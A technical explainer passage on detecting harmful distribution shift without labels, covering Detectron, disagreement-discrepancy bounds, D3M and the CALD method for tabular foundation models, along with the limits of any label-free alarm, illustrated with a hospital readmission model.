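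## Alarms that force the model to disagree with itself

Labelled rows determine a model's predictions only for rows that resemble them. Suppose all of the hospital's labelled patients are under 85. Many models predict readmission about equally well for these patients, but some give a 95-year-old a 20% risk and others 70%, and the labels don't show which is right. To measure how much the labels leave undetermined, an alarm can train a second model that must stay accurate on the labelled patients while contradicting the first model on the new batch. The second model can do this with little loss of accuracy if the new patients differ from the labelled ones. Otherwise, each contradiction also worsens its predictions for similar labelled patients.

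The second model needs some restriction. If any column separates new patients from old ones, such as a code from a new billing system, a flexible enough second model can stay accurate on every old patient and reverse its answer whenever the new code appears. That would set off the alarm even if the code has nothing to do with readmission. The methods below differ mainly in how they restrict the second model and what they measure afterwards.

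### Detectron

Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, introduced Detectron, which builds the second model in the same way as the first. Both are of the same type, for example gradient-boosted trees, and learn from the same labelled rows. The second model also has to be about as accurate as the first on held-back old rows. On the new batch, it trains with a loss called disagreement cross-entropy. If $f(x)$ is the first model's prediction, $C$ the number of classes and $q_c(x)$ the second model's probability for class $c$, the loss is

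$$\ell_{\text{dis}}(x) = -\frac{1}{C-1} \sum_{c \neq f(x)} \log q_c(x).$$

Suppose there are three classes and the first model predicts class 1. If the second model assigns the classes probabilities of 80%, 15% and 5%, the loss is the average of 1.90 and 3.00, or 2.45. If it assigns them 10%, 45% and 45%, the loss falls to 0.80. With two classes, using this loss is the same as training the second model on the opposite of the first model's prediction.

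Detectron adds this loss to the ordinary cross-entropy on the old labelled rows, but gives each row of the batch a weight of $1/(n+1)$, where $n$ is the size of the batch. In a batch of 128 patients, all 128 contradictions together have a weight of 128/129, slightly less than one old patient. The second model should therefore contradict the first only where doing so barely raises its loss on the old data.

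One extra model may find only some of the possible contradictions, so Detectron trains up to five in sequence, each only on the batch rows that no earlier one has contradicted. The test statistic is the share of the batch that at least one of them contradicts. Because this share is above zero even for unshifted data, Detectron repeats the procedure on 100 batches of old rows and raises an alarm if the new share exceeds the 95th percentile of the old shares. A second version averages the probabilities from the first model and the extra ones, computes the entropy of the average for each row, and compares old and new entropies with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test.

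Ginsberg and colleagues found some evidence that contradictions are related to errors. On a dataset of small photos, the first model's accuracy on the rows that remained uncontradicted rose as Detectron added more models. This means the first model had got a disproportionate share of the contradicted rows wrong.

The result depends on how long the extra models train. In the photo experiment, the difference between the new and old shares peaked after about 50 training steps, then shrank as the extra models came to contradict nearly every row in both sets. Detectron therefore stops training early when accuracy on old data falls by more than 5%. It can also miss a harmful shift, because a very simple type of model may be unable to contradict itself.

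### An upper bound on the error

Detectron's statistic doesn't translate into an accuracy. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, used forced disagreement to derive an upper bound on the error rate. They call the second model $h'$ a critic and define the disagreement discrepancy as

$$\Delta(h, h') = \Pr_{\text{new}}\bigl(h(x) \neq h'(x)\bigr) - \Pr_{\text{old}}\bigl(h(x) \neq h'(x)\bigr).$$

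If the critic always gave the true label, every disagreement would be an error of the first model $h$, and the discrepancy would be exactly the increase in its error rate. The true labels of the new rows are unknown, but one can search for the critic with the largest discrepancy. The method assumes that this largest discrepancy is at least as large as that of the true labels. This is plausible because the critic is chosen to contradict the model as much as possible, and the true labels are not. Under this assumption, the following bound holds with probability $1 - \delta$:

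$$\text{error}_{\text{new}} \le \widehat{\text{error}}_{\text{old}} + \hat\Delta(h, h') + \sqrt{\frac{(n_{\text{old}} + 4\,n_{\text{new}})\,\ln(1/\delta)}{2\,n_{\text{old}}\,n_{\text{new}}}}$$

Suppose the hospital's model is wrong on 20% of old patients, and the best critic contradicts it on 5% of old patients and 30% of new ones. The discrepancy is 25 points. With 1,000 patients on each side and $\delta$ = 5%, the last term adds 8.7 points, so the error rate on new patients is at most 54%.

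Rosenfeld and Garg restrict the critic to a linear function of either the network's embeddings or its logits. This choice matters in the earlier example of two equally confident groups, where the model is right for 90% of group A and 70% of group B. Suppose only group B arrives after the shift. If the embeddings separate the groups, a critic can contradict the model on every patient in group B and none in group A. It then disagrees on 100% of new patients and 50% of old ones, so the bound is 20% + 50% = 70%, leaving aside the sampling term. The bound is valid but very loose, since the true error rate is 30%. It would also be 70% if only group A arrived and the error rate fell to 10%.

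If the logits have the same distribution in both groups, a critic that uses only logits cannot achieve any discrepancy, and the resulting bound of 20% is too low. Logits therefore give tighter bounds but may miss a difference between groups, while embeddings give safer bounds that also react to harmless changes.

Tests on 11 image collections showed this trade-off. For networks trained in ordinary ways, the bound from embeddings held for every shift, but it was 28 points away from the true error on average. The bound from logits held for 98.9% of shifts and was 15 points away on average. ATC, which counts predictions below a confidence threshold, was 6.7 points off on average, but it overestimated accuracy for 70% of shifts.

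The bound from logits held for only 75% of shifts when the networks were trained with domain-adversarial methods, which make old and new embeddings hard to tell apart. Rosenfeld and Garg had expected this. A critic with a discrepancy of 25 points can also serve as a domain classifier with 62.5% accuracy, by labelling the rows where it disagrees with the model as new. Training that prevents old and new rows from being separated therefore also prevents large discrepancies, even if the model's errors have increased.

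### Disagreement without retraining

Detectron needs the old training data and a new round of training for every batch. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) proposes D3M, which needs neither. D3M gives the model a Bayesian last layer, which produces a normal distribution over logits for each row instead of a single set. It predicts the class with the highest average probability. To generate disagreement, it draws logits from each row's distribution, converts them to probabilities and samples a class from those.

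One such draw for the whole batch gives a disagreement rate, the share of rows whose drawn class differs from the prediction. D3M repeats this many times and keeps the highest rate. It also computes this maximum for many batches of held-back old rows, and raises an alarm if the new batch's maximum is above a chosen percentile of the old maximums.

This statistic is closely related to average confidence. Without temperature scaling, the chance that the drawn class differs from the prediction is one minus the model's confidence. If the model is 80% confident for each of 100 patients, a draw differs from the prediction for about 20 of them on average, and the largest count across 100 draws is about 30. If accuracy falls but confidence doesn't change, this maximum stays about the same. D3M does use a temperature, which changes how much each row counts, but the statistic still depends only on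 the model's distribution over logits.

The table shows the share of shifted batches that several methods detected on a heart-disease dataset, where the shift is a change of hospital.

| Method | False-alarm level | 10 patients | 20 patients | 50 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectron, disagreement | 5% | 24% | 57% | 82% |
| Detectron, entropy | 5% | 45% | 88% | 100% |
| Domain classifier | 5% | 15% | 51% | 98% |
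| Black-box shift detection | 5% | 13% | 22% | 46% |
| D3M | 10% | 38% | 25% | 69% |

Nguyen, Shui and colleagues describe D3M as comparable to the best alternatives, but their comparison seems to favour it. They set D3M's false-alarm level at 10%, while their figures for the other methods are identical to those Ginsberg and colleagues measured at 5%. The comparison also leaves out the entropy version of Detectron, which did best on this dataset. D3M's results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 points for batches of 50.

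Their test on hospital records is more informative because it includes a harmless change. They trained a model on admissions before 2018 to predict death within 14 days. Its performance hardly changed in later years, and D3M raised few alarms. When they trained it on patients aged 18 to 52 and added older patients to the test data, performance clearly fell, and all the methods, including D3M, detected the change.

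### Why a PFN needs a different method

Detectron is impractical here because building a second PFN like the first would require another pretraining run on millions of synthetic tables. D3M needs a last layer that has learned a distribution from the hospital's labels, but a PFN has the same weights for every table and uses the hospital's labels only as context. Retraining the PFN on the hospital's data would take a lot of compute and could make it less accurate.

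A linear critic would be easier to transfer, because it leaves the network unchanged and the hospital could fit one to the PFN's embeddings. But Rosenfeld and Garg tested linear critics only on image networks finetuned on the old data. A PFN has never trained on the table in question, and it is an open question whether its embeddings support equally reliable bounds.

Calibrated Anchor-Loss Disagreement (CALD) briefly trains only the PFN's decoder, the small network at the end that turns each row's embedding into class probabilities. In TabPFN v2.5, the decoder has about 75,000 weights for a two-class task, and in TabICL v2 it has about 526,000. CALD resets the decoder to its original weights before every new run, so the model that makes the hospital's predictions doesn't change.

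### How CALD works

CALD uses three sets of rows. The support set $D$ provides context, as in any prediction with a PFN. The anchor set contains other old patients with known outcomes. The batch contains the new patients, without outcomes. The anchor and batch rows both enter the network as query rows with the same support set.

The original model first predicts a class for each row of the batch. These predictions are the pseudolabels $\hat y_j$, and they stay fixed from then on. CALD then trains the decoder's weights $\theta$ on the sum of two losses:

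$$L_{\text{anc}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{n_a} \sum_{i=1}^{n_a} \log q_\theta(y_i \mid x_i, D)$$

$$L_{\text{batch}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{n_b} \sum_{j=1}^{n_b} \frac{1}{C-1} \sum_{c \neq \hat y_j} \log q_\theta(c \mid x_j, D)$$

The first loss term is the ordinary cross-entropy on the $n_a$ anchor rows, which rewards correct predictions. The second is Detectron's disagreement cross-entropy on the $n_b$ batch rows, which rewards the decoder for contradicting the pseudolabels. With two classes, a patient whose pseudolabel has a probability of 95% contributes a disagreement loss of 3.0, and one at 55% contributes 0.8.

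After $T$ steps of gradient descent, CALD records the anchor loss, $\lambda = L_{\text{anc}}(\theta_T)$. Nguyen and colleagues used $T = 50$ and batches of 128 rows in their main experiments. To find which values of $\lambda$ are normal, CALD repeats the procedure on 50 batches of old rows, with the same support and anchor sets. These batches need no labels, because CALD uses pseudolabels for them too.

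The alarm goes off if the new batch's anchor loss is unusually low. With 50 old batches and a 5% false-alarm level, the threshold is the third-lowest old loss. Suppose the old losses range from 0.61 to 0.80 and the third-lowest is 0.64. A new batch whose final loss is 0.45 sets off the alarm, while one at 0.70 does not. A formal bound on false alarms applies if the hospital fixes all settings in advance.

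Detectron and CALD use the same disagreement loss but measure different things. Detectron gives disagreement so little weight that contradictions should occur only where they barely raise the rest of the loss, and it counts them. CALD gives the two averages equal weight, so the pressure to contradict is strong everywhere, and it measures the resulting loss on old patients, the anchor loss. Measuring this loss instead of counting contradictions may make CALD less sensitive to overtraining, because the anchor loss can still differ between batches after the decoder has contradicted every pseudolabel.

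Because TabPFN predicts each query row separately, the new patients can affect the anchor loss only by changing the decoder's weights. Unlike an ordinary forward pass, CALD thus has a step whose result depends on the batch as a whole.

### Why a low anchor loss suggests a shift

A low anchor loss is the warning sign, even though a low loss normally means good predictions. The anchor loss measures predictions for old patients after the decoder has been trained both to fit the anchor rows and to contradict the batch's pseudolabels. If the batch resembles the anchor rows, contradicting the pseudolabels also pushes the anchor predictions in the wrong direction, which keeps the anchor loss high. If the decoder can separate the batch from the anchor rows, it can contradict the pseudolabels without affecting the anchor predictions much, and the anchor loss falls.

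The gradients make this precise. Let $g_a$ be the gradient of the anchor loss and $g_b$ the gradient of the disagreement loss. A training step with a small learning rate $\eta$ changes the anchor loss by approximately

$$-\eta\,\lVert g_a \rVert^2 - \eta\,\langle g_a, g_b \rangle.$$

The first term is always a decrease. The second is an increase if the inner product $\langle g_a, g_b \rangle$ is negative, meaning the two gradients point in broadly opposite directions.

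To calculate this product, Nguyen and colleagues simplify the decoder to a single linear layer. They report that training only the last layer gives practically the same results as training the whole decoder. For one row, the gradient of such a layer is the difference between the predicted and target probabilities, multiplied by the row's embedding $h$. The inner product for an anchor row and a batch row is then a product of two numbers:

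$$\langle g_a, g_b \rangle = \underbrace{\langle p_a - t_a,\; p_b - t_b \rangle}_{\text{label factor}} \times \underbrace{\langle h_a, h_b \rangle}_{\text{similarity}}$$

Here $p$ is the predicted probabilities and $t$ is the target. For whole sets, the inner product is the average of this quantity over all pairs of an anchor row and a batch row.

Suppose an anchor patient returned to hospital, and the model had given this outcome a probability of 0.9. With "returns" as the first class, the prediction is (0.9, 0.1) and the target is (1, 0), so the difference is (−0.1, 0.1). A patient in the batch has the pseudolabel "returns", with a probability of 0.95. The target for disagreement is the opposite class, (0, 1), so the difference is (0.95, −0.95). The label factor is −0.1 × 0.95 − 0.1 × 0.95 = −0.19. If the pseudolabel's probability were only 0.55, the factor would be −0.11.

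If the pseudolabel were the other class, the label factor would be positive (+0.19 in the first case). After the average embedding is subtracted, embeddings of patients from different classes tend to point in opposite directions, which makes their similarity negative and the product negative too. For familiar patients, the two gradients should therefore conflict whether or not the classes match.

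### When the model is confidently wrong

Nguyen and colleagues informally explain CALD by saying that a PFN is less certain about shifted rows, so its predictions are easier to contradict. This doesn't cover the most dangerous case, where the model is wrong but confident. The table below continues the two-class example with one anchor patient and one batch patient. Both embeddings have length 1, and their similarity is 1 for a familiar patient and 0.1 for an unfamiliar one. $\lVert g_a \rVert^2$ is 0.02, so without a batch the anchor loss would change by −0.02 times the learning rate.

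| Patient in the batch | Label factor | Similarity | Product | Change in anchor loss, divided by learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, 95% confidence | −0.19 | 1 | −0.19 | +0.17 |
| Familiar, 55% confidence | −0.11 | 1 | −0.11 | +0.09 |
| Unfamiliar, 95% confidence | −0.19 | 0.1 | −0.019 | −0.001 |
| Unfamiliar, 55% confidence | −0.11 | 0.1 | −0.011 | −0.009 |

Similarity has a much larger effect than confidence here. With two classes, the confidence in a pseudolabel is always between 50% and 100%, so it can change the label factor at most twofold, while similarity can fall to zero. CALD can therefore detect unfamiliar patients even when the model is 95% confident about them, which alarms based only on confidence cannot do.

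This works only if the patients are also unfamiliar in the embedding. The calculation does not use the true outcomes of the batch patients, so the first row of the table applies whether the model is right or confidently wrong about patients whose embeddings resemble those of the anchor patients. In both cases, the anchor loss stays high and there is no alarm.

Confidence may matter more over 50 steps than in the first one. As the decoder starts to contradict a pseudolabel, that label's probability falls and the label factor shrinks. If the pseudolabel's probability has fallen to 5% and the anchor patient's is still 90%, the factor is only −0.01. An uncertain prediction reaches this point sooner than a confident one, so it interferes with the anchor rows for fewer steps. An unfamiliar batch should therefore produce the clearest signal when its predictions are uncertain and a weaker one when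 they are confident.

### The separation theorem

Nguyen and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the expected anchor loss is lower for a shifted batch than for an unshifted one:

$$\mathbb{E}[\lambda_{\text{unshifted}}] - \mathbb{E}[\lambda_{\text{shifted}}] \;\ge\; T\eta\,(\gamma - \epsilon B) - O(T^2\eta^2)$$

The constant $\gamma$ measures how strongly the two gradients conflict on unshifted data. It is the negative of the average product of label factor and similarity. The constant $\epsilon$ is an upper limit on the absolute cosine between any anchor embedding and any embedding in the shifted batch, so it is zero if every anchor embedding is perpendicular to every embedding in the batch. $B$ depends on the length of the longest embedding and the largest label factor. If $\epsilon$ is smaller than $\gamma / B$, the first term is positive and grows with the number of steps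 and the learning rate. The last term limits this growth, because the approximation becomes less accurate as the decoder moves away from its original weights.

The proof also assumes that the model is mostly right and confident on unshifted data, that embeddings are centred on their average and form distinct groups by class, and that the steps are small. With 50 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, the highest rate Nguyen and colleagues considered, their formula guarantees small enough steps only if no embedding is longer than about 1.4.

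The condition on $\epsilon$ is very hard to meet because it covers every pair of rows. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.1 and no embedding is longer than 1. A single anchor patient whose true class has a probability of 0.05 can raise the largest label factor to about 1.8. The cosine between any anchor patient's embedding and any new patient's embedding would then have to be between about −0.06 and 0.06. One new patient who closely resembles an anchor patient would violate the condition, even if all the other new patients were completely unfamiliar.

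Nguyen and colleagues estimated the condition on ten benchmarks, and it held on none of them. They therefore claim a guarantee only for extreme shifts, in which old and new data barely overlap. Even for those shifts, the reason to expect nearly perpendicular embeddings is the single-layer attention argument from the previous section. For ordinary shifts, the theorem describes a possible mechanism, and the evidence for CALD comes from measurements.

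### What the gradients did in practice

The main measurement uses the actual gradients instead of the theorem's worst-case constants. Nguyen and colleagues averaged $g_a$ and $g_b$ over the 50 steps, took the inner product of the averages, and compared shifted with unshifted batches. The theory predicts a less negative product for shifted batches, and this held on nine of the ten datasets with TabPFN and a learning rate of 0.001.

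The gap between the gradient products was weakest or had the wrong sign on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos, and on the heart-disease data. The anchor loss also hardly differed between shifted and unshifted batches on these two datasets. This supports the proposed mechanism, since the signal was missing where the gradients suggested it would be. But the result depends on the settings, because CALD detected every shifted batch of CIFAR-10 with TabPFN in the main tests, where the learning rate could differ between datasets.

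A second check tracked individual training steps on six datasets. The anchor loss fell faster when the two gradients were better aligned, on all six datasets for shifted batches and on four for unshifted batches. On the other two, the gradients for unshifted batches were almost exactly opposed throughout, so their alignment varied too little to measure a correlation.

Nguyen and colleagues also recorded the gradients in more detail for six datasets and both models, and the next table shows some of the results. The cosine is that of the angle between $g_a$ and $g_b$ before training starts, so −1 means that they point in exactly opposite directions. The relative length compares the length of $g_b$ on shifted batches with its length on unshifted ones over all 50 steps. The last column is the unshifted anchor loss minus the shifted one, which must be positive for CALD to work. Camelyon17 contains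 images of tissue samples from several hospitals, and Folktables contains US census data on income.

| Dataset and model | Change in accuracy | Cosine, unshifted | Cosine, shifted | Relative length of $g_b$ | Fall in anchor loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covertype, TabPFN | −83.5 points | −0.70 | +0.24 | 52% | 0.163 |
| Covertype, TabICL | −83.5 points | +0.08 | +0.09 | 24% | 0.468 |
| Camelyon17, TabICL | −8.9 points | −0.19 | −0.61 | 85% | 0.180 |
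| Diabetes readmission, TabPFN | +2.3 points | −1.00 | −0.97 | 65% | 0.352 |
| Folktables, TabPFN | −3.1 points | +0.99 | +0.99 | 94% | −0.004 |

The anchor loss can fall because the gradients become less opposed, because $g_b$ becomes shorter, or both. On Covertype, the forest data from the previous section, both happened with TabPFN. With TabICL, the angle between the gradients barely changed, but $g_b$ shrank to about a quarter of its length.

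The explanation is less convincing for Camelyon17. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the signal there to the shorter gradient, but $g_b$ was only 15% shorter on shifted batches, while the cosine was three times as negative. The conflict should therefore have been stronger under the shift and the anchor loss higher, yet the anchor loss fell. Either the angle changed during training, or the first-order calculation leaves out something important.

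In the diabetes data, when the patients changed from emergency to planned admissions, the anchor loss ended at about 0.4 instead of 0.75, although accuracy had improved slightly. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to the small change in angle, but that change weakens the conflict by only 3%, whereas the shorter gradient weakens it by 35%. The model was no less certain about the new patients before training, so initial uncertainty can't explain the shorter gradient. Easy contradictions could explain it, since $g_b$ shrinks once the decoder has reversed most pseudolabels. The example also shows that the signal responds to changes among patients whom the model predicts correctly, even though these changes don't reduce its accuracy.

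The theory predicts that the cosine of the starting angle is negative on unshifted data, but it was positive in 6 of the 12 combinations of dataset and model, and its sign could change from one random seed to the next. One possible reason is that the proof uses centred embeddings, while the algorithm doesn't centre them. CALD doesn't need a negative cosine, because it only compares new batches with old ones. But these results suggest that the calculation for the first step is a poor guide to what happens over 50 steps.

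In 4 of 30 dataset-model combinations, the anchor loss was higher on shifted batches than on unshifted ones for most random seeds. CALD raises an alarm only when the loss is low, so it tends to miss such shifts. All four shifts were benign, so CALD was right not to raise an alarm, but the theory does not rule out harmful shifts that also raise the loss.

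## What an alarm without labels cannot detect

No alarm described so far, including CALD, uses the outcomes of the new rows. Some failures are therefore impossible to detect with any score, and others are detectable only under an assumption about how the data changed.

### When outcomes change but inputs do not

Let $A$ be any alarm rule that takes a batch of new rows and returns 1 for an alarm and 0 otherwise. The support set, the anchor set and the threshold are fixed in advance. If the rows are independent draws from $p(x)$, the probability of an alarm is

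$$\Pr(\text{alarm}) = \int A(x_1, \dots, x_n)\; p(x_1) \cdots p(x_n)\; dx_1 \cdots dx_n.$$

This formula contains no labels. In a pure concept shift, $p(y \mid x)$ changes and $p(x)$ does not, so the integral has the same value before and after the shift. The detection rate therefore equals the false-alarm rate. An alarm that flags 5% of unshifted batches also flags 5% of shifted ones, even if the model is now wrong about every patient. Adding embeddings or gradients doesn't help, because they are functions of the same rows. Nor do larger batches, since the argument holds for any $n$.

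Suppose 20% of the hospital's patients are frail. Of these, 60% are readmitted, compared with 5% of the others. A model that has learned these rates predicts readmission for frail patients only, and both its accuracy and its average confidence are 88%. Then a home-visit programme cuts the readmission rate of frail patients to 20%. Accuracy falls to 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 20% = 80%, but the patients' recorded columns look the same and average confidence is still 88%.

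Nguyen and colleagues simulated such a change on ten datasets by permuting the class labels of the test rows. With two classes, this means swapping the labels. In a separate test, they changed the class frequencies. The table shows CALD's AUROC with TabPFN for six of the datasets. Credit Default contains data on Taiwanese credit-card clients.

| Dataset | No shift | Labels permuted | Accuracy lost when labels are permuted | Class frequencies changed |
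|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit Default | 0.57 | 0.56 | 66.5 points | 0.94 |
| Diabetes readmission | 0.55 | 0.54 | 77.3 points | 0.58 |
| Bank Marketing | 0.61 | 0.60 | 82.7 points | 0.57 |
| Adult Income | 0.51 | 0.51 | 64.9 points | 0.98 |
| Covertype | 0.57 | 0.79 | 87.2 points | 1.00 |
| Heart disease | 0.88 | 0.87 | 52.2 points | 0.76 |

With permuted labels, the AUROC stayed within 0.03 of its no-shift value on nine of the ten datasets. Covertype was the exception because the experiment sampled its test rows by class, so relabelling also changed the mix of inputs slightly. On the heart-disease data, the AUROC was high even without a shift, which Nguyen and colleagues attributed to a quirk in how they split the old data. The proof already guarantees the main result, so this experiment mostly confirms that no label information leaks into the detector. It doesn't measure how often real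 concept shifts leave the inputs unchanged.

Many changes in the relation between inputs and outcomes also change the inputs. In the Brazilian kidney registry, the truncated records of 2015 changed both the inputs and their relation to deaths, so an alarm on the inputs could have gone off. Outcomes can also affect later inputs. If the hospital's table has a column for previous admissions, a successful home-visit programme will eventually lower the numbers in it.

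Without labels, an alarm can detect a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes only if that change is linked to the inputs, for example if the relation changes only when the inputs change too. Even then, the alarm responds only to the inputs. Suppose a hospital begins home visits that affect patients' outcomes, and in the same month starts to admit more frail patients. The alarm may go off, but the new admissions would have triggered it without the home visits. If no such link exists, detecting the change requires new labels, for example from an audit of a few cases.

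### When inputs change but errors do not

Under covariate shift the inputs do change, so an alarm has something to detect. As with the two age groups earlier, however, the size of the change is a poor guide to the harm. Nguyen and colleagues explain this with a short lemma. Let the error region $M$ be all combinations of a row and a label for which the model is wrong, and let $r = p_{\text{new}} / p_{\text{old}}$ be how much more likely a combination has become. Then

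$$\mathrm{acc}_{\text{old}} - \mathrm{acc}_{\text{new}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\bigl[(r - 1)\,\mathbf{1}_M\bigr] = \Pr_{\text{new}}(M) - \Pr_{\text{old}}(M).$$

Accuracy is one minus the probability of the error region, so it changes only when probability enters or leaves that region.

In this example, the model's error region holds 10% of the data. The total change in the table is the total variation distance, the share of probability that must move to turn the old distribution into the new one.

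| What moves | Total change | Error region afterwards | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 10% | 90% |
| 40% of the data, within the region where the model is right | 40% | 10% | 90% |
| 8% of the data, into the error region | 8% | 18% | 82% |
| 8% of the data, out of the error region | 8% | 2% | 98% |

In the third row, combinations in the error region become 1.8 times as likely on average, which gives the loss of (1.8 − 1) × 10% = 8 points. An alarm based on inputs or embeddings responds to movement anywhere, so it will often react more strongly to the harmless move of 40% than to the harmful move of 8%.

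Nguyen and colleagues found this pattern in a simulation with two input columns. They moved the inputs along the boundary between the classes, which doesn't make the inputs harder to classify. CALD stayed near chance when the inputs moved 0.7 standard deviations but raised alarms at 2.1 and 7.1. It also raised false alarms under several benign shifts in real data.

The lemma also implies an upper limit on the harm. The total variation distance is the largest change in the probability of any region, including the error region, so accuracy can't fall by more than that distance. (Nguyen and colleagues state a limit twice as large, which is correct but looser than necessary.) Under covariate shift, if the total variation distance between the old and new inputs is at most 3%, the model has lost at most 3 percentage points of accuracy. Showing that the distance is this small is much harder than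 failing to find a difference, especially with many columns.

Nguyen and colleagues write that no label-free statistic can detect probability moving into the error region. This claim seems too strong for covariate shift, where $r$ depends only on the inputs. In that case, the reweighting method from the section on confidence can estimate the loss directly if enough old rows resemble the new ones. The lemma shows only that an alarm cannot reliably detect harm if it ignores where the model made mistakes on old data.

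It also assumes that every kind of new patient had some chance of appearing in the old data. If 5% of new patients are unlike any old ones, the old labels contain no direct evidence about them, and the model's accuracy on them could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. Even with a perfect estimate for everyone else, the overall accuracy could then fall anywhere within a 5-point range.

### A second signal for harm

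To separate harmful shifts from benign ones, Nguyen and colleagues propose to combine the anchor loss with a second signal, the confidence drop:

$$\mu = \underbrace{\text{average probability of the true label}}_{\text{anchor set}} \;-\; \underbrace{\text{average confidence}}_{\text{new batch}}$$

The combined alarm goes off only if the anchor loss is unusually low and $\mu$ is above a threshold. It can therefore remove some of CALD's alarms but never add any.

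The signal $\mu$ is meant to estimate the loss of accuracy, which requires the average probability of the true label to match the old accuracy. The two can differ even for a well-calibrated classifier, although Nguyen and colleagues say that they match. For example, a calibrated two-class model that is 80% confident about every patient is right in four cases out of five. It gives the true label a probability of 80% in those cases and 20% in the fifth, which averages 68%. Without any shift, $\mu$ is then 68% − 80% = −12 points, although no accuracy has been lost. A threshold set on old batches would account for this offset. Using average confidence in both terms would remove it, and $\mu$ would then equal the loss estimated by the difference of confidences (DoC).

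A harder problem is confidence on the new rows. The proof assumes that a share $\alpha$ of the new patients is so unfamiliar that the model gives all of them the same prediction, while the rest come from the old distribution. Let $a$ be the old accuracy, $c$ the model's confidence in that common prediction, and $f$ the share of unfamiliar patients for whom it is right. Leaving aside errors in calibration on the old data,

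$$\mu = \alpha\,(a - c), \qquad \text{loss of accuracy} = \alpha\,(a - f).$$

$\mu$ equals the loss only if $c = f$. With 20% unfamiliar patients, an old accuracy of 90% and a confidence of 60%, $\mu$ is 6 points. If the common prediction is right for 60% of these patients, the loss is also 6 points. If it is right for 30%, the loss is 12 points, and if it is right for 90%, there is no loss. The hospital needs outcomes for the unfamiliar patients to find out which case applies, because the missing quantity is again the overconfidence gap on new data. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can verify this assumption directly without labels.

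The assumption of a common prediction is also an idealisation, because in Nguyen and colleagues' experiments the embeddings moved closer together under shift but did not merge. When they replaced unshifted rows with shifted ones on Covertype, the average distance of TabPFN's embeddings from their mean shrank by a factor of 2.1. On Waterbirds, which contains photos of birds in front of unusual backgrounds, it fell only from 8.9 to 7.2.

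Nguyen and colleagues tested the signals with TabPFN on seven benign and eight harmful shifts. The averages for the confidence drop alone are calculated from their results for each dataset.

| Alarm | No alarm under benign shifts | Alarm under harmful shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor loss alone | 50% | 80% |
| Confidence drop alone | 76% | 97% |
| Both required | 83% | 77% |

Requiring both signals removed many false alarms and only slightly reduced detection. But the confidence drop alone detected far more harmful shifts than the combination, with only slightly more false alarms under benign shifts. If the two thresholds allow about the same number of false alarms on unshifted data, this suggests that the simpler signal provided most of the benefit.

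That result depends on the choice of shifts. Six of the eight harmful shifts involve images or text. On all eight, the model became less confident as it became less accurate, and the confidence drop crossed its threshold in at least 89% of batches. If a model remains confident while it fails, the combined alarm does not fire, even when the anchor loss alone would have triggered an alarm. The opposite error occurred on Bank Marketing, where confidence fell sharply under a benign shift, so the confidence signal did not remove any false alarms.

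### One set of inputs, two possible accuracies

Published impossibility results concern estimating accuracy on the new data, a more ambitious goal than detecting a change. Garg and colleagues prove that a method can estimate accuracy for any classifier only if its assumptions about the shift, together with the old labelled data and the new inputs, uniquely determine $p_{\text{new}}(y \mid x)$, so no single method works for every kind of shift. They illustrate this with a case where the shift is either covariate shift or label shift, and nobody knows which.

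In the earlier example, the test result is present in 40% of readmitted patients and 10% of the others. The model predicts "no readmission" for everyone and is right 90% of the time. Now the share of patients with the result rises from 13% to 16%.

| Explanation | Readmission rate now | Accuracy now |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift: the result is more common, and each patient's risk is as before | 10.7% | 89.3% |
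| Label shift: more patients return, and each group has the result as often as before | 20% | 80% |

Both explanations produce exactly the same inputs, so the hospital could not distinguish them even with infinitely many unlabelled patients. With the 4.8-point margin, the shift is benign under one explanation and harmful under the other. An alarm can detect a change, but the hospital can determine which row applies only from background knowledge. A new referral policy would suggest covariate shift, and an epidemic would suggest label shift.

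*Beyond Discrepancy* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion about learning. It assumes that some representation of the data predicts the labels equally well before and after the shift. Even under this assumption, old labelled data and new unlabelled data are generally not enough to find that representation. For example, if older patients in the old data also had more previous admissions, either age or the number of previous admissions would predict readmission. When older patients without previous admissions arrive, predictions based on the two columns differ, and only new outcomes can show which column to use.

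*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) proves a version of this result for prediction sets that should cover each class at a stated rate. More unlabelled rows describe the inputs more precisely, but they don't show how labels are distributed over them. According to the paper, guarantees are still possible under assumptions that link old and new data, such as covariate shift, label shift or a limit on the density ratio.

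If the ratio is at most 2, meaning that no combination of row and label has become more than twice as likely, the lemma implies that the error rate can at most double, say from 10% to 20%. This gives the hospital a worst case without any detector. But the hospital can't check this limit with unlabelled rows, because it applies to labels as well as inputs.

*Unsupervised optimal deep transfer learning for classification under general conditional shift* (2025) allows both the class frequencies and the inputs within each class to change, provided that the same function reweights the inputs in every class. It proves that, under this assumption, old labelled data and new inputs determine the new joint distribution of inputs and labels. The proof requires that the function belongs to a suitable family, that every old class still occurs, and that the classes' input distributions are linearly independent,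 so that no class is a mixture of the others.

### Other failures, by what unlabelled rows can reveal

| Change | What unlabelled rows can reveal | CALD's stated scope |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The change, and also the loss of accuracy if old and new rows overlap enough | Main use, with a guarantee only for extreme shifts |
| Label shift | The new class frequencies, if the classes have distinct inputs | Excluded, though tested |
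| New class | Its presence, if its members look unusual | Excluded, with partial theory for extreme cases |
| Adversarial inputs | Crude or frequent manipulation | Excluded |
| Broken data pipeline | Most errors of format and range, and some mix-ups | Excluded, left to checks before the alarm runs |
| Concept shift with unchanged inputs | Nothing | Excluded |

Label shift is common in public health, according to *A Semiparametric Efficient Approach To Label Shift Estimation and Quantification* (2022). *Generalized Bayes Quantification Learning under Dataset Shift* (2020) gives the example of causes of death, whose frequencies differ between hospitals and the community, although a given cause probably produces similar symptoms in both. The 2020 paper describes a method that uses labelled rows to estimate how often a classifier confuses the classes, counts the classifier's predictions on the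 unlabelled rows, and solves for the class frequencies in those rows.

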